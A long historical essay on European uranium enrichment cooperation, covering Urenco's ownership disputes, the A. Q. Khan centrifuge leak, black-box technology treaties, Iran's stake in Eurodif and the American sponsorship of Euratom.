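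In August 1993, more than twenty years after the treaty came into force, Urenco Ltd absorbed Centec and became the owner of all the plants, completing the unification. Before this, the Netherlands had an interest chiefly in Almelo and Britain in Capenhurst. Afterwards each partner had an equal interest in every plant, so a new order no longer had to benefit one country more than another.

### The Brazil dispute

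Until then, a large order could bring work to one partner's plant but political trouble to its government. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil nuclear power stations, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Brazil was a military dictatorship and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Urenco was to supply enriched uranium for two of the reactors from 1981, which would require a large expansion at Almelo.

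The Dutch government consented to the supply in the Joint Committee in March 1976, when a veto would have had the most effect. Opposition then grew in the Netherlands, and a small coalition party threatened to bring down the government over the safeguards. Dutch ministers asked for stricter terms, especially on how Brazil would store the plutonium it separated from used fuel. The British and West German governments did not want to reopen an agreed contract, and Brazil refused conditions it considered discriminatory.

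The Netherlands could still delay the expansion of Almelo. Its partners replied by threatening to end the treaty once the ten years were up in 1981, and West Germany warned that it would build a plant on its own territory. At the end of 1977 a new Dutch government agreed to the expansion and accepted weaker safeguards than the Netherlands had sought.

Around the beginning of February 1978, the Dutch parliament approved the expansion of the Almelo plant but demanded a firmer agreement with Brazil on plutonium before deliveries began. The CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily* (1978) judged that the Dutch had little leverage, because Britain and West Germany were willing to supply Brazil without them. The two countries could also have claimed enormous damages if parliament had refused the expansion. Some West German businessmen were disappointed that it was approved, since they wanted an excuse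 to push the Dutch out of Urenco and build at Gronau, just across the border.

In March, about 45,000 people, possibly more, demonstrated in Almelo against the expansion. Later that month a member of the British parliament asked Benn, by then energy secretary, whether Britain would veto the exports. Benn replied that there was "no need for a veto" because the safeguards were adequate (Hansard, 1978). Two months later another minister was still describing "prolonged discussions" with the Dutch, German and Brazilian governments (Hansard, 1978). The Dutch parliament finally approved the supply at the end of June.

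The Dutch did obtain a say at a later stage, when there would be plutonium to store. Brazil had agreed in January to store any plutonium from Urenco's uranium under international rules. If the International Atomic Energy Agency had no such rules by the time they were needed, Brazil and all three Urenco governments would have to agree on special ones, according to Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*.

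Notes exchanged in September 1978 required West Germany to get Dutch agreement before it let Brazil re-export uranium enriched in the Netherlands or any nuclear material made from it (*Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië*, published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series). West Germany also promised to seek Dutch agreement to any change in the physical protection of the material.

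These rights mattered less than they might have. In April 1981 it emerged that Capenhurst, not Almelo, would enrich the uranium for Brazil, and the September notes covered only uranium from the Netherlands. The order was also much smaller than planned, because Brazil's nuclear programme had run into delays and money problems.

In December 1978 the Dutch government agreed to a West German plant at Gronau. Hansard (1979) reports that the three governments settled on 600 tonnes of capacity at Almelo, 400 at Capenhurst, and a third operating company in West Germany. They were also discussing extending their collaboration until at least 1991. The Germans might have built at Gronau anyway, but the dispute had given them a good argument for not relying on a Dutch site. Siting the German pilot plant in the Netherlands had been part of the original reassurance about German enrichment. By trying to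 impose stricter safeguards, the Dutch probably helped to end an arrangement that had reassured them.

Another dispute shows that a veto has limited effect when a government chooses not to use it. In the late 1970s and 1980s Urenco enriched uranium from Namibia, which South Africa occupied illegally. The Netherlands recognised a United Nations decree against this trade, but Britain and West Germany did not. Campaigners criticised the Dutch government for failing to act through the Joint Committee. The government argued that Urenco did not own the uranium and could not tell where it came from. The UN Council for Namibia sued Urenco and the Dutch state in 1987, but Namibia became independent in 1990 before the court ruled.

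### Trying to sell a company that governments control

In 2013 all the shareholders wanted to sell. Britain wanted to reduce its national debt. RWE and E.ON had been interested in selling for more than a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power convinced them to do so. As late as 2012, the Dutch government had wanted to keep the existing owners. It changed its mind in May 2013, partly because a minority stake made less sense if the other owners sold, and partly because a buyer would pay more for control of the whole company. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) cites an estimated value of about $15 billion.

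The Dutch attached conditions, partly because the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. They wanted the three governments to have rights that overrode those of the new shareholders. The governments would oversee new enrichment contracts and the hiring of directors, and could dismiss directors who put security at risk. They could also reject buyers, limit their holdings or take away their votes. British and German representatives, and some possible buyers, warned that nobody would find such shares attractive.

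Hibbs and Rengifo considered the danger small because governments, not shareholders, were responsible for protecting the technology. A new owner could neither obtain the designs nor get a plant built in its own country without the consent of all three governments. If they were right, the treaty already gave the Dutch most of the protection they needed. But Hibbs and Rengifo also thought that private owners from elsewhere might press the Joint Committee to relax its oversight, and that having owners in the three countries had reminded the governments of their duties. The Dutch conditions would have reduced that pressure by giving the buyer less power.

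By November 2016 the sale had stalled. Bannink attributes this to the shareholders' wish to sell the company while keeping control of its sensitive parts. Any one of the three governments could also have blocked the sale in the Joint Committee, so the terms had to satisfy the most cautious of them. The treaty's controls, which in principle made it safe to sell Urenco to outsiders, also reduced the company's value to those buyers.

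Urenco's ownership therefore remains split into thirds, and the company is growing again. Bannink wrote in 2020 that the world had too much enrichment capacity, and that Urenco's order book had fallen from more than €21 billion in 2010 to €10.6 billion. But in October 2025 the company announced another centrifuge hall at Almelo, according to the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*. The hall should add about 750 tonnes a year from 2030, which is more than Almelo's entire capacity under the 1979 settlement. Urenco had already announced another expansion in December 2023.

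Urenco is also preparing to make a new fuel, high-assay low-enriched uranium, at Capenhurst. The encyclopaedia article *Urenco Group* reports that in 2025 the construction company Costain won a contract to upgrade the site for Europe's first plant for this fuel. It contains between 5 and 20 per cent uranium-235, more than most reactors use now, and some new reactor designs need it. It also needs less further enrichment than ordinary fuel to reach weapons grade, so the three governments will have more to consider when it is exported.

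### Equal shares and technical strength

The three countries were probably able to agree on equal shares in 1970 because their technology was roughly equal. Each country had its own centrifuge and could have continued alone, though at greater cost. A partner with a clear lead would have had less reason to accept a third of the company, and might have kept its technology to itself, as France did in Eurodif.

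The three partners held equal shares in Urenco, but their technology was less equal than it seemed. Britain had been enriching uranium on an industrial scale since 1953, while the Netherlands had concealed the failure of its test plant. Within three years of the treaty, the Dutch design was no longer a contender. If equal shares had depended on equal technology, Britain and West Germany would then have had grounds to demand larger ones, but they kept the equal split.

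The royalty rule may help explain this, because it let the better designers earn more without taking votes from the others. The partners also kept paying similar amounts. Bannink puts Dutch investment at 1.2 billion guilders between 1970 and 1983, and the German government's contribution up to 1992 at roughly the same. Once the joint companies owned the new inventions, no partner could easily take its part of the technology and leave.

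Technical strength still affected how much influence an equal vote gave a country. In 1978 the Netherlands had a vote equal to Britain's and West Germany's, but those two countries no longer needed the Dutch centrifuge, and West Germany was ready to replace the Dutch site.

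## Urenco: protecting the centrifuge design

The Treaty of Almelo gave each partner a veto over sending centrifuge technology abroad. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took knowledge of the technology home to Pakistan. Britain and West Germany had no chance to object, because nobody had told them he had access to it. The three governments later let the United States and France use the centrifuges, on terms meant to keep the design secret.

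### What Khan saw

In 1972 Khan joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco. *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file on the affair, says FDO hired him to work on documents graded up to secret. Through a misunderstanding, it says, these came to include Urenco documents, although his clearance for that project was only "restricted", the lowest grade. The summary is inconsistent, because it also says he was cleared to secret.

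Even with clearance, a citizen of a fourth country needed the Joint Committee's express consent under the partners' rules to see confidential information. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons in December 1979 that nobody had asked for this consent (Hansard (1979)). A security officer later had to retire for failing to inform the committee.

Khan probably learned most at Almelo, where he spent 16 days translating documents about the German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce there. He also spent several days in a part of the site called the "brain box", and someone saw him in the production area with a writing pad. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped to translate them. As with model weights, a stock check would not have revealed theft by copying, because the originals would still have been in place.

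According to *Part 1*, British officials saw no grounds to believe that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. India's nuclear test in May 1974 may have changed his mind about what to do with his knowledge. If so, even careful vetting in 1972 would have found nothing, and only repeated checks could have caught the change. Officials also assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see material that would help a country build a bomb, although nobody had designed the vetting with that risk in mind.

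No court ever established what Khan took. An Amsterdam court convicted him in 1983, but on 28 March 1985 an appeal court annulled the verdict and the summons that had started the case. Prosecutors decided not to try again. In January 2004 an archivist found that the court's file was missing, according to *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan* (2005), a report by the Dutch archives inspectorate (Rijksarchiefinspectie).

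In February 1980 the Dutch parliament received an edited report of the government's inquiry, which found no conclusive proof that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets. Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch online archive on nuclear energy, notes that the inquiry did consider it plausible that Pakistan had gained sensitive knowledge and saved considerable time. Because the edited version left out Khan's access to what was then one of the most advanced centrifuge designs, its cautious wording is weak evidence that little had leaked. The full text, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), was not released until 22 December 2005.

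Pakistan's later actions are stronger evidence that much of the centrifuge design had leaked. In February 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, cites experts who saw a resemblance between parts of a Dutch design and a Pakistani centrifuge that dealers sold to at least Iran and Libya.

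### The warnings

Security concerns in the Netherlands led to Khan's removal from the centrifuge project in 1975, and he left for Pakistan around the end of that year. The Joint Committee did not hear about the concerns or his departure.

The best-documented warnings came from Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO. Veerman said in September 1976 that Khan had asked him the year before to photograph centrifuge drawings, and that he had received several offers of a free ticket to Pakistan. According to the Dutch interior ministry's review, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), Veerman twice telephoned the office of a director at FDO's parent company in 1975 without giving his name, but the ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor, cautiously because the supervisor was on good terms with Khan. That September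 he gave the parent company's directors a specific account of his suspicions, with an officer of the Dutch security service present.

Veerman's accounts of when he warned his superiors differ. He told the police in 1980 that he had done so while Khan still worked at FDO, but the 1979 inquiry dated the warning to September 1976, about nine months after Khan had left. Even if the later date is right, the security service had a named suspect for more than two and a half years before April 1979, when press reports prompted Britain to ask for an explanation.

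FDO had reasons to keep quiet. In mid-1977 Veerman showed its directors a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. According to the security service's record of a later interview with Veerman, an FDO manager said the letter would be dangerous for the firm if the police got it, and that it would be better to burn it. The firm was also doing business with Pakistan. A lawyer who had defended FDO recalled a judicial investigation into parts it had sent there at Khan's request.

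In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job the following July. The Dutch national ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected with what Veerman had told the security service. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later concluded that the dismissal probably was connected with his reports, and recognised him as a whistleblower in 2020.

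The long silence about Khan may have done as much harm as his original access. He kept writing to former colleagues for more information and could still travel to the Netherlands, while Pakistan bought components in Europe. Tam Dalyell, the member of parliament who had called the 1979 debate, argued that British officials would have recognised the purpose of some of these orders sooner if they had known about Khan. This is plausible, since Britain did not place export controls on one of the components until November 1978, three years after Khan left the Netherlands.

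It is less clear why the Dutch authorities kept the matter to themselves. Dalyell suspected embarrassment, because nuclear policy could bring down a Dutch government. In January 1980 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, raised the possibility that officials in The Hague may not have fully understood the significance of what Khan had done (Hansard (1980)). Lamont said Britain had received no satisfactory explanation.

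### Whether the partnership caused the leak

British politicians disagreed at the time about how far to blame Urenco. Ray Whitney, another member of parliament, pointed out that Khan had never worked for the company and said the fault lay with the Dutch authorities (Hansard, 1979). FDO was a Dutch firm under Dutch security rules, and a purely Dutch programme could have hired the same man through the same subcontractor. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004) blames security problems and help, some of it unwitting, from Khan's former teachers and colleagues, which also could have happened without a multinational company.

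However, the partnership put more designs within Khan's reach. The German documents were at Almelo only because the partners were pooling their designs, and they needed translating because the partners worked in different languages. A purely Dutch programme would have exposed only Dutch designs, although these included an advanced one, which Stop Wapenhandel notes was still under development when Khan had access to it.

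Pooling designs raises the risk that each one will leak. Suppose each of three countries has a 5 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given decade, independently of the others. The chance of a leak in at least one country is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, whether or not they pool their designs. If each country holds only its own design, each design faces a 5 per cent risk. If all three hold all the designs, a leak in any one country exposes every design, so the risk to each rises to about 14 per cent.

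The partnership also provided a check that a national programme would have lacked. If the Dutch had followed the rules, British and West German officials would have seen Khan's name before he saw the documents, and either government could have refused him access. But each government enforced the common rules on its own territory and the committee had no inspectors, so it depended on the Dutch authorities to bring it the case.

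The partners changed this very little. In September 1979 the Joint Committee judged its rules adequate in principle and decided to monitor them more closely, with regular reports from each country's security authorities. These authorities would still report largely on themselves. Dalyell suggested moving Urenco's plant out of the Netherlands, but Thatcher replied that this "would not be appropriate or feasible" (Hansard (1980)). Once a third of the business was in the Netherlands, the other partners had no proportionate way to punish a Dutch lapse.

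The evidence supports only a limited criticism of multinational ownership. Sharing made the German design available to a careless Dutch contractor, and after the breach the people who knew about it were in a different country from some of the people who could have acted on it. But the failures in hiring and vetting were national, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that multinational ownership caused the leak.

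### Selling the machine without the design

Even after the leak, the three governments let other countries use the centrifuge. They agreed in the 1990s to let Urenco build a plant in the United States, and in 2005 to supply centrifuges to France. Both countries already had nuclear weapons, so the main risks were another leak and the creation of a new competitor. These terms are often described as a black-box arrangement, in which a host or partner can use a machine but has no access to its design.

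Three treaties set out these terms. The German law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the text of one in *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994). The Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the other two, *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007) and *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012).

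| | Washington, 1992 | Cardiff, 2005 | Paris, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Urenco's three and the United States | Urenco's three and France | Urenco's three, France and the United States |
| Plants covered | Urenco's plant at Eunice, New Mexico | Plants in France that use the shared technology | Any further plants in the United States |
| Plant owner | At first a venture of Urenco and American firms, now Urenco | The French company Areva, now Orano | Urenco or Areva |
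| Machine maker | Urenco's technology business, which became ETC | ETC | ETC, whose staff may also give technical support on site |
| Who may see classified designs | People whom the American regulator or a European partner's security agency has authorised | Cleared citizens of the four countries who need the information for their work; others only if all four governments agree | People with clearance from their own country and approval from the American regulator or the Europeans' joint agency |
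| What the host may not do | Use the plant or its uranium for explosives, or pass the technology to outsiders | Let the French plants make weapons-grade uranium for bombs | Use the plants or their uranium for explosives, or pass the technology to outsiders |

### Why one company makes the machines

Under the Treaty of Cardiff, Urenco and Areva became equal owners of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which does the centrifuge research and makes the machines. Its owners run separate enrichment plants and compete for the same customers.

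Areva needed centrifuges because it wanted to replace an ageing diffusion plant as soon as possible. If it had bought them directly from Urenco, it would have depended on its main European rival, which could have supplied them late or charged more. The treaty dealt with this by entitling each company to as many machines as it certified it needed. ETC also may not discriminate between customers in the four countries.

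Competition law was another reason to keep the businesses apart. According to Urenco, the European Commission approved the joint venture in 2006 on condition that the owners remained competitors in enrichment and that no commercially sensitive information about their plants passed between them through ETC. A company's orders for centrifuges reveal how much capacity it plans to add, so a rival that saw ETC's order book could adjust its own prices and plans.

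The separation also helped to protect the design. Article VII requires the governments to ensure that owning shares in ETC, directly or indirectly, gives nobody access to classified information. Areva could therefore own half the manufacturer and collect half its profits without learning how the machines worked. But the treaty did not exclude French citizens, so a French engineer at ETC with the right clearance could see whatever the job required.

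France did gain a say over the technology. A committee of the four governments supervises ETC and makes every decision unanimously, as Urenco's Joint Committee does. It decides whether ETC's technology may leave the four countries, where ETC may build factories and whether its ownership may change. In return, France accepted much the same limit on separate commercial research as the Treaty of Almelo had placed on Urenco's founders. France and Areva must offer ETC any new centrifuge project before pursuing it alone, and must offer ETC the results before using them.

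The treaty's rules on leaks cover much of what went wrong with Khan. A country's security agency must promptly tell the committee and the other agencies about any loss or reasonable suspicion of one. It must then investigate and report the results and what it has done to prevent a repetition. The committee can demand a report at any time. However, only the country where the leak happened can prosecute, and the others still depend on it to tell them about the leak.

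### How much the United States may see

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to license the plant at Eunice, so the Treaty of Washington provided for classified information to go to the commission first. The main protection was therefore a set of promises about what the American government would do with the information, which makes "black box" a misleading description of the American arrangement. The United States may not use the information for any purpose outside the agreement without the three governments' written consent, and it may not lower the information's classification without the consent of their joint security agency. If it loses any of the information, it must tell the three governments without delay.

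The United States also wanted to protect nuclear information. American law classes many nuclear secrets as Restricted Data, which officials cannot freely share with foreigners. Data from a plant on American soil can fall into this category even if the centrifuges are European, so the companies that supplied the technology might have been unable to see how their own machines were performing.

An annex to the Treaty of Paris governs which data from the plant can go to Europe. The Europeans first write a guide to the data they expect from the plant, based on their experience elsewhere, and the American government must accept it. An American citizen approved by the regulator then compares the plant's data with the guide before anything goes to Europe. Suppose the guide gives a range of 90 to 110 for some measure of performance. A reading of 104 can go to the Europeans because they would learn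 nothing new from it, but a reading of 120 has to stay in the United States while officials consider whether it might be new. The officials may ask the Europeans to show that they already know about such results, but without telling them the reading. The regulator also checks a random sample, usually once a year.

The negotiators thought new data were a remote possibility, so the procedure may rarely block anything. It still shows how far the two sides went to let a foreign machine operate without either giving away more than it intended. The European governments kept the design, and the American government could keep any new data from the machine.

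If the Treaty of Paris ends, its rules on peaceful use, secrecy and transfers continue for as long as any of the technology or material remains in the United States, unless all the governments agree that it is no longer usable. But no clause could physically stop the American government from seizing a plant and taking the machines apart. Doing so would break its promises to four allies and risk losing ETC's spare parts and support. The arrangement therefore protects the design much better against a curious employee than against a host government that has decided to take it.

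The ban on explosive uses also prevents the United States from using Urenco's centrifuges for its weapons programme, which is one reason the US Department of Energy has continued to support American enrichment technology. Nuclear-weapon states have accepted these terms for fuel, but the American case suggests they will also want their own enrichment technology for military purposes.

### Iran's stake in Eurodif

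France had imposed similar terms on its partners in Eurodif thirty years before it joined ETC. Those partners were entitled to enriched uranium but not to the technology. Iran's shah lent about $1 billion towards the project in the mid-1970s, and Iran acquired an indirect stake that entitled it to about a tenth of the enriched uranium.

Investors evidently accepted these terms when they needed fuel more than technology. The shah planned many reactors, and the United States then dominated the Western supply of enriched uranium. Even Italy and Belgium, which had considered joining Urenco, accepted the terms.

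After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for the loan back. It later also claimed its share of the uranium, but France did not deliver any. The two governments argued about the money until they reached a settlement in 1991. Under the settlement, France finished repaying the loan with interest, and Iran kept its indirect stake.

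France's terms protected the technology completely in this dispute, because Iran had no designs to copy, no plant to seize and no engineers who had learned to run one. The terms protected Iran much less, because it had only a legal claim against a company whose plant and product were in France. An investor in a black-box arrangement therefore depends on good relations with the host, or on finding a court or arbitrator that the host will obey.

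Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that Iran cannot rely on foreign enrichment. This is partly a later justification, since Iran had itself stopped paying and had other reasons to want nuclear technology during its war with Iraq. But withholding the technology did not stop Iran from looking elsewhere, and it began buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network while the dispute with France was still going on.

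## Why the United States sponsored Euratom

The United States kept enrichment technology from France about twenty years before France kept it from its partners in Eurodif. At the end of 1954 the French atomic energy agency asked Britain for help in building an enrichment plant. The British were interested, but in February 1955 they had to refuse because the Americans objected under earlier agreements on sharing nuclear information. The US government still wanted Western Europe to have nuclear power. It wanted France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to develop it together, under a body with authority over all six, and it was prepared to pay part of the cost.

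The idea for Euratom was European. Its main promoters were Jean Monnet, the French head of the European Coal and Steel Community, and Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister. Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, found no sign of a high-level American effort to promote such a body before June 1955, when the Community's six foreign ministers met at Messina and agreed to study the idea.

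### What the Americans wanted

West Germany worried American officials most. The occupying powers had barred it from significant nuclear work until 1955. In 1954 its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on West German territory. Skogmar does not consider this a firm guarantee, because Adenauer qualified it with the legal doctrine that a change of circumstances can end an obligation. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, also feared that a later German government might accept neutrality in return for reunification.

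Dulles (1956), in *Memorandum from John Foster Dulles to Dwight D. Eisenhower*, argued that a six-country institution with real powers of inspection would make military uses of atomic energy easier to control and tie West Germany more firmly to its neighbours. President Eisenhower hoped for still more. He had told the National Security Council in November 1955 that a united Western Europe could become a third great power, after which the United States could "sit back and relax somewhat".

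American policy had made controls more urgent. In December 1953 Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries help with civil nuclear energy after years of secrecy. But uranium reactors produce plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, so each new national programme would need policing. Dulles thought one large organisation would do this better than many separate governments.

Historians stress different parts of the policy. Skogmar gives the most weight to the German question. *The Peaceful Atom as Political Weapon* (Krige 2008) describes how the State Department used the American lead in nuclear technology to divert French and German resources into a civilian power programme. Both accounts fit the aims Dulles sent to American embassies in May 1956, which included tying West Germany to the West, subduing its rivalry with France and preventing the diversion of nuclear material.

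Trade mattered less, but it helped to win over the US Atomic Energy Commission. Energy cost about twice as much in Western Europe as in the United States, so nuclear power would become competitive there first. In a progress report circulated to the National Security Council in mid-1958 (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*), the commission and the State Department expected that it would take several generations of reactors before nuclear power became economical in the United States, and that building some of the middle generations abroad would be the cheapest way for the US government to reach that point.

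### Better terms for six countries than for one

Dulles had threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if France did not ratify the European Defence Community, a planned common army, but the French parliament rejected it in August 1954. He learned from this to be discreet, and American officials mostly avoided public pressure over Euratom. They relied for influence on the terms on which they would share nuclear materials and knowledge.

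In March 1956 Dulles told the embassies that a real community could expect "substantially greater resources" than its members could obtain separately. The main condition was that Euratom have the same authority over nuclear fuel as an owner would. The United States also held rights to most of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, and in July it agreed that Euratom could take over Belgium's side of the arrangement. Skogmar, relying on the historian Jonathan Helmreich, doubts that this offer had much effect, because uranium was becoming plentiful.

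Meanwhile the United States kept negotiating with individual countries, and in June 1956 it signed nuclear agreements with France and West Germany. Each country had reason to fear that the other would get a better separate deal if Euratom failed. Skogmar thinks this threat had little effect on France, which could see how much the Americans wanted an agreement.

American pressure had more effect on West Germany. German industry wanted to buy from the United States and Britain and regarded Euratom as a French attempt to impose state control. The atomic energy minister, Franz Josef Strauss, went to Washington in May 1956 to find out whether West Germany could get American help on its own, but Dulles defended Euratom's controls. Adenauer had already overruled his reluctant ministers, telling them that American pressure was growing. *Between Pax Americana and an Pact Atomica* describes American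 influence on the West German position as indirect yet crucial.

The Americans hoped to see Euratom in place before a European common market, since they expected talks on the market to take years and perhaps fail. But West Germany insisted on linking the two, and the six countries signed both treaties on 25 March 1957.

### The dispute over renouncing the bomb

In January 1956 Monnet's Action Committee, a group of party and trade union leaders from the six countries, demanded that Euratom be exclusively peaceful. Monnet's plan would have barred members from having their own nuclear weapons. American officials privately agreed, but both Monnet and the US ambassador in Paris, Douglas Dillon, advised them to keep quiet. Dillon expected strong protest in France if people saw the renunciation of nuclear weapons as an American project.

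France had started secret weapons studies at the end of 1954 and set money aside for them the following May. Some French officials wanted Euratom because German resources could help pay for a combined civil and military programme. In West Germany, the opposition Social Democrats hoped Euratom would keep both countries from getting the bomb. Strauss publicly opposed Euratom on free-market grounds but privately admitted that he wanted to preserve the option of a German weapon.

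In the spring of 1956, Spaak proposed a compromise under which no member would test a bomb for five years, after which Euratom would vote on whether members could make weapons. Dulles had suggested something similar to French visitors that February. The French government could accept the idea as a basis for discussion, since it did not expect to have a bomb for four or five years. It assured parliament in July that the military work would continue, and parliament backed Euratom by 332 votes to 181.

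Adenauer and the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, settled the matter in Paris in November 1956, during the Suez crisis. American opposition to the British and French operation in Egypt had just shown both men how little they could count on Washington. Adenauer accepted that France could do the research it needed to explode a bomb within four years. In return, Mollet agreed to exceptions from Euratom's monopoly on nuclear supplies and promised to work to complete both treaties at the same time.

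The negotiators later exempted members' defence sectors from inspection. The treaty therefore contained neither a renunciation of weapons nor a moratorium. Euratom could inspect West Germany's whole nuclear industry but only the part of France's that the French government classed as civil. The Americans had wanted the two countries to be treated equally, but they did not press the point because France might then have rejected Euratom and perhaps the Common Market with it.

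### The joint enrichment plant

France also wanted Euratom to build an enrichment plant, which French officials thought they could not afford alone. In December 1955 the State Department's European office proposed that the United States supply the know-how and some of the money for the plant, perhaps to be built in the Saar, on the border between France and West Germany. The six countries would run the plant together and guarantee by treaty that its output served only peaceful purposes.

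Dulles's adviser on atomic energy, Gerard Smith, objected. The plant would need vast amounts of electricity, which Western Europe was short of. (American enrichment plants used about 12 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States in 1956.) The technology was also close to weapons work, and Communists might one day take the plant over. Smith added that the United States would give up its monopoly on selling enriched uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission also firmly opposed the plan, and one commissioner pointed out that American law prohibited such help.

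The United States offered fuel instead. On 22 February 1956 Eisenhower set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for power and research abroad. In November the Atomic Energy Commission published low prices, the same as American users paid. Some Europeans suspected dumping, because the American weapons budget had paid for the enrichment plants and their surplus was growing. Suppose each unit of enrichment costs 20 for running the plant and 15 for building it. A new European plant would have to charge 35, while the United States could charge 25 and still cover its running costs.

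Cheap American enriched uranium made a joint enrichment plant look like a waste of money to everyone except France. Adenauer did not agree to finance one through Euratom. The "three wise men", experts whom the governments had appointed to plan Euratom's power programme, also argued against a plant for the time being. American diplomats had warned Monnet's circle not to raise the subject. France decided to build its own plant, at great expense, and lost much of its interest in Euratom.

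American limits on satellite launches later strengthened Europe's case for its own rocket, but cheap American fuel weakened the case for uranium enrichment in most of the Six. West Germany and the Netherlands did not commit to commercial enrichment until 1970, when they joined Britain in the Treaty of Almelo.

The refusal may have made French enrichment harder to control. The European office had argued that a shared plant would bring enriched uranium under inspection. Instead, France built a plant for military use that was not subject to Euratom's inspections. But a shared plant limited to peaceful purposes could not lawfully have supplied French weapons, so France might have wanted a second plant anyway.

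### The agreement of 1958

Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958), signed in Brussels on 8 November, fulfilled the United States' promise of better terms. The two sides planned to build American-type reactors in the six countries.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Reactors | About 1 million kilowatts of capacity by the end of 1963; two reactors could be finished by the end of 1965 |
| Construction | At most $350 million: about $215 million from European sources and up to $135 million in American credit |
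| Research | A ten-year programme, with about $50 million from each side in the first five years |
| Fuel | Up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235, not counting material that Euratom returned |
| Plutonium | An American offer to buy any surplus for up to ten years |

The American credit could cover up to 39 per cent of the construction cost. Euratom would borrow the money and lend it to the electricity companies. A separate scheme, designed mainly for countries outside Euratom, let them defer payment for fuel, but only for projects with a combined capacity of 500,000 kilowatts. By June 1959, the United States had shipped only 286 kilograms of uranium-235 abroad for peaceful purposes.

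The Atomic Energy Commission also took on some of the risk of using a new kind of fuel. An electricity company could not know how much the fuel elements would cost to make or how long they would last in the reactor. According to CVCE's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Joint Nuclear Power Program* (1958), the planners aimed for a manufacturing charge of $100 per kilogram of uranium for one standard type, with each tonne yielding 10,000 megawatt-days of heat. If manufacturers would not offer good enough guarantees, the commission would provide them itself and bear part of the cost when the fuel failed early.

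Congress had its own reasons to approve the programme. Senator John Pastore noted in opening the hearings that American firms would make the reactors and that the work would supplement nuclear development at home (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Agreement for Cooperation With Euratom*, 1959).

### Letting Euratom inspect itself

When the United States supplied nuclear material to a single country, it normally kept the right to send its own inspectors. But under the 1958 agreement, Euratom would do the inspecting, using rules on records and access much like those in its own treaty. Euratom also had to approve the design of plants that used American material and store surplus plutonium. The United States could consult and exchange visits with Euratom to check that the system worked, and could end the programme if it did not.

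In April 1956, Monnet had asked that Euratom exercise the controls itself, arguing that this was very important. The term "self-inspection" is slightly misleading, because no electricity company or national government inspected itself. Euratom's inspectors answered to a commission that served all six countries, so a German plant could not count on getting a German inspector. But all six were allies, and outsiders had to trust them not to overlook one another's violations.

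Sterling Cole, the American head of the new International Atomic Energy Agency, argued that his agency should safeguard the material. He feared that otherwise other regions would demand the same privilege and his agency would lose its main purpose. In the report that Lay circulated, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission replied that the six countries' ties to the United States through NATO justified a special arrangement. They also judged that inspection by the agency was politically impossible at the time.

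Cole did win some concessions. His agency got the first option to buy surplus plutonium from the programme, and Euratom agreed to consult it with the aim of making the two safeguards systems compatible. Euratom also agreed to discuss transferring safeguards once the agency had its own system, but did not promise to accept the agency's inspectors.

In 1958 the agency could not have taken over the work immediately. Its board first formally discussed safeguards in June 1959 and then postponed a decision, according to another progress report by the two American bodies, circulated in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Cole's warning about precedent was more serious. By then several countries had become reluctant to accept the agency's safeguards, and exempting America's closest allies cannot have helped persuade them.

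But it was probably not the main cause. India led the opposition on general principle, and the many direct agreements between supplier and customer countries also bypassed the agency. Skogmar adds that the United States never again accepted self-inspection for its nuclear exports, so the wave of regional exemptions that Cole feared did not follow. In 1973 Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons agreed to let the agency verify Euratom's findings.

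### Three power stations

In May 1959 five groups of electricity companies intended to propose reactors for completion by 1963, and two more groups intended to propose reactors for completion by 1965. Together these would have been enough to reach the million kilowatts. The companies built only three power stations under the programme, at Garigliano in Italy, at Gundremmingen in West Germany and at Chooz, on the French side of the Belgian border. These had about two-thirds of the planned capacity. Garigliano began supplying electricity in early 1964, and the other two missed even the 1965 deadline.

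The energy shortage that the three wise men had expected did not arrive. They wrote their report after the Suez crisis, when they expected Europe's energy imports to double or even triple and saw dependence on Middle Eastern oil as a political danger, according to CVCE's *The failure of Euratom*. By mid-1959 Western Europe had a large surplus of coal, economic growth had slowed, tension in the Middle East seemed to have eased, and prospectors had found new oil reserves and natural gas in the Sahara.

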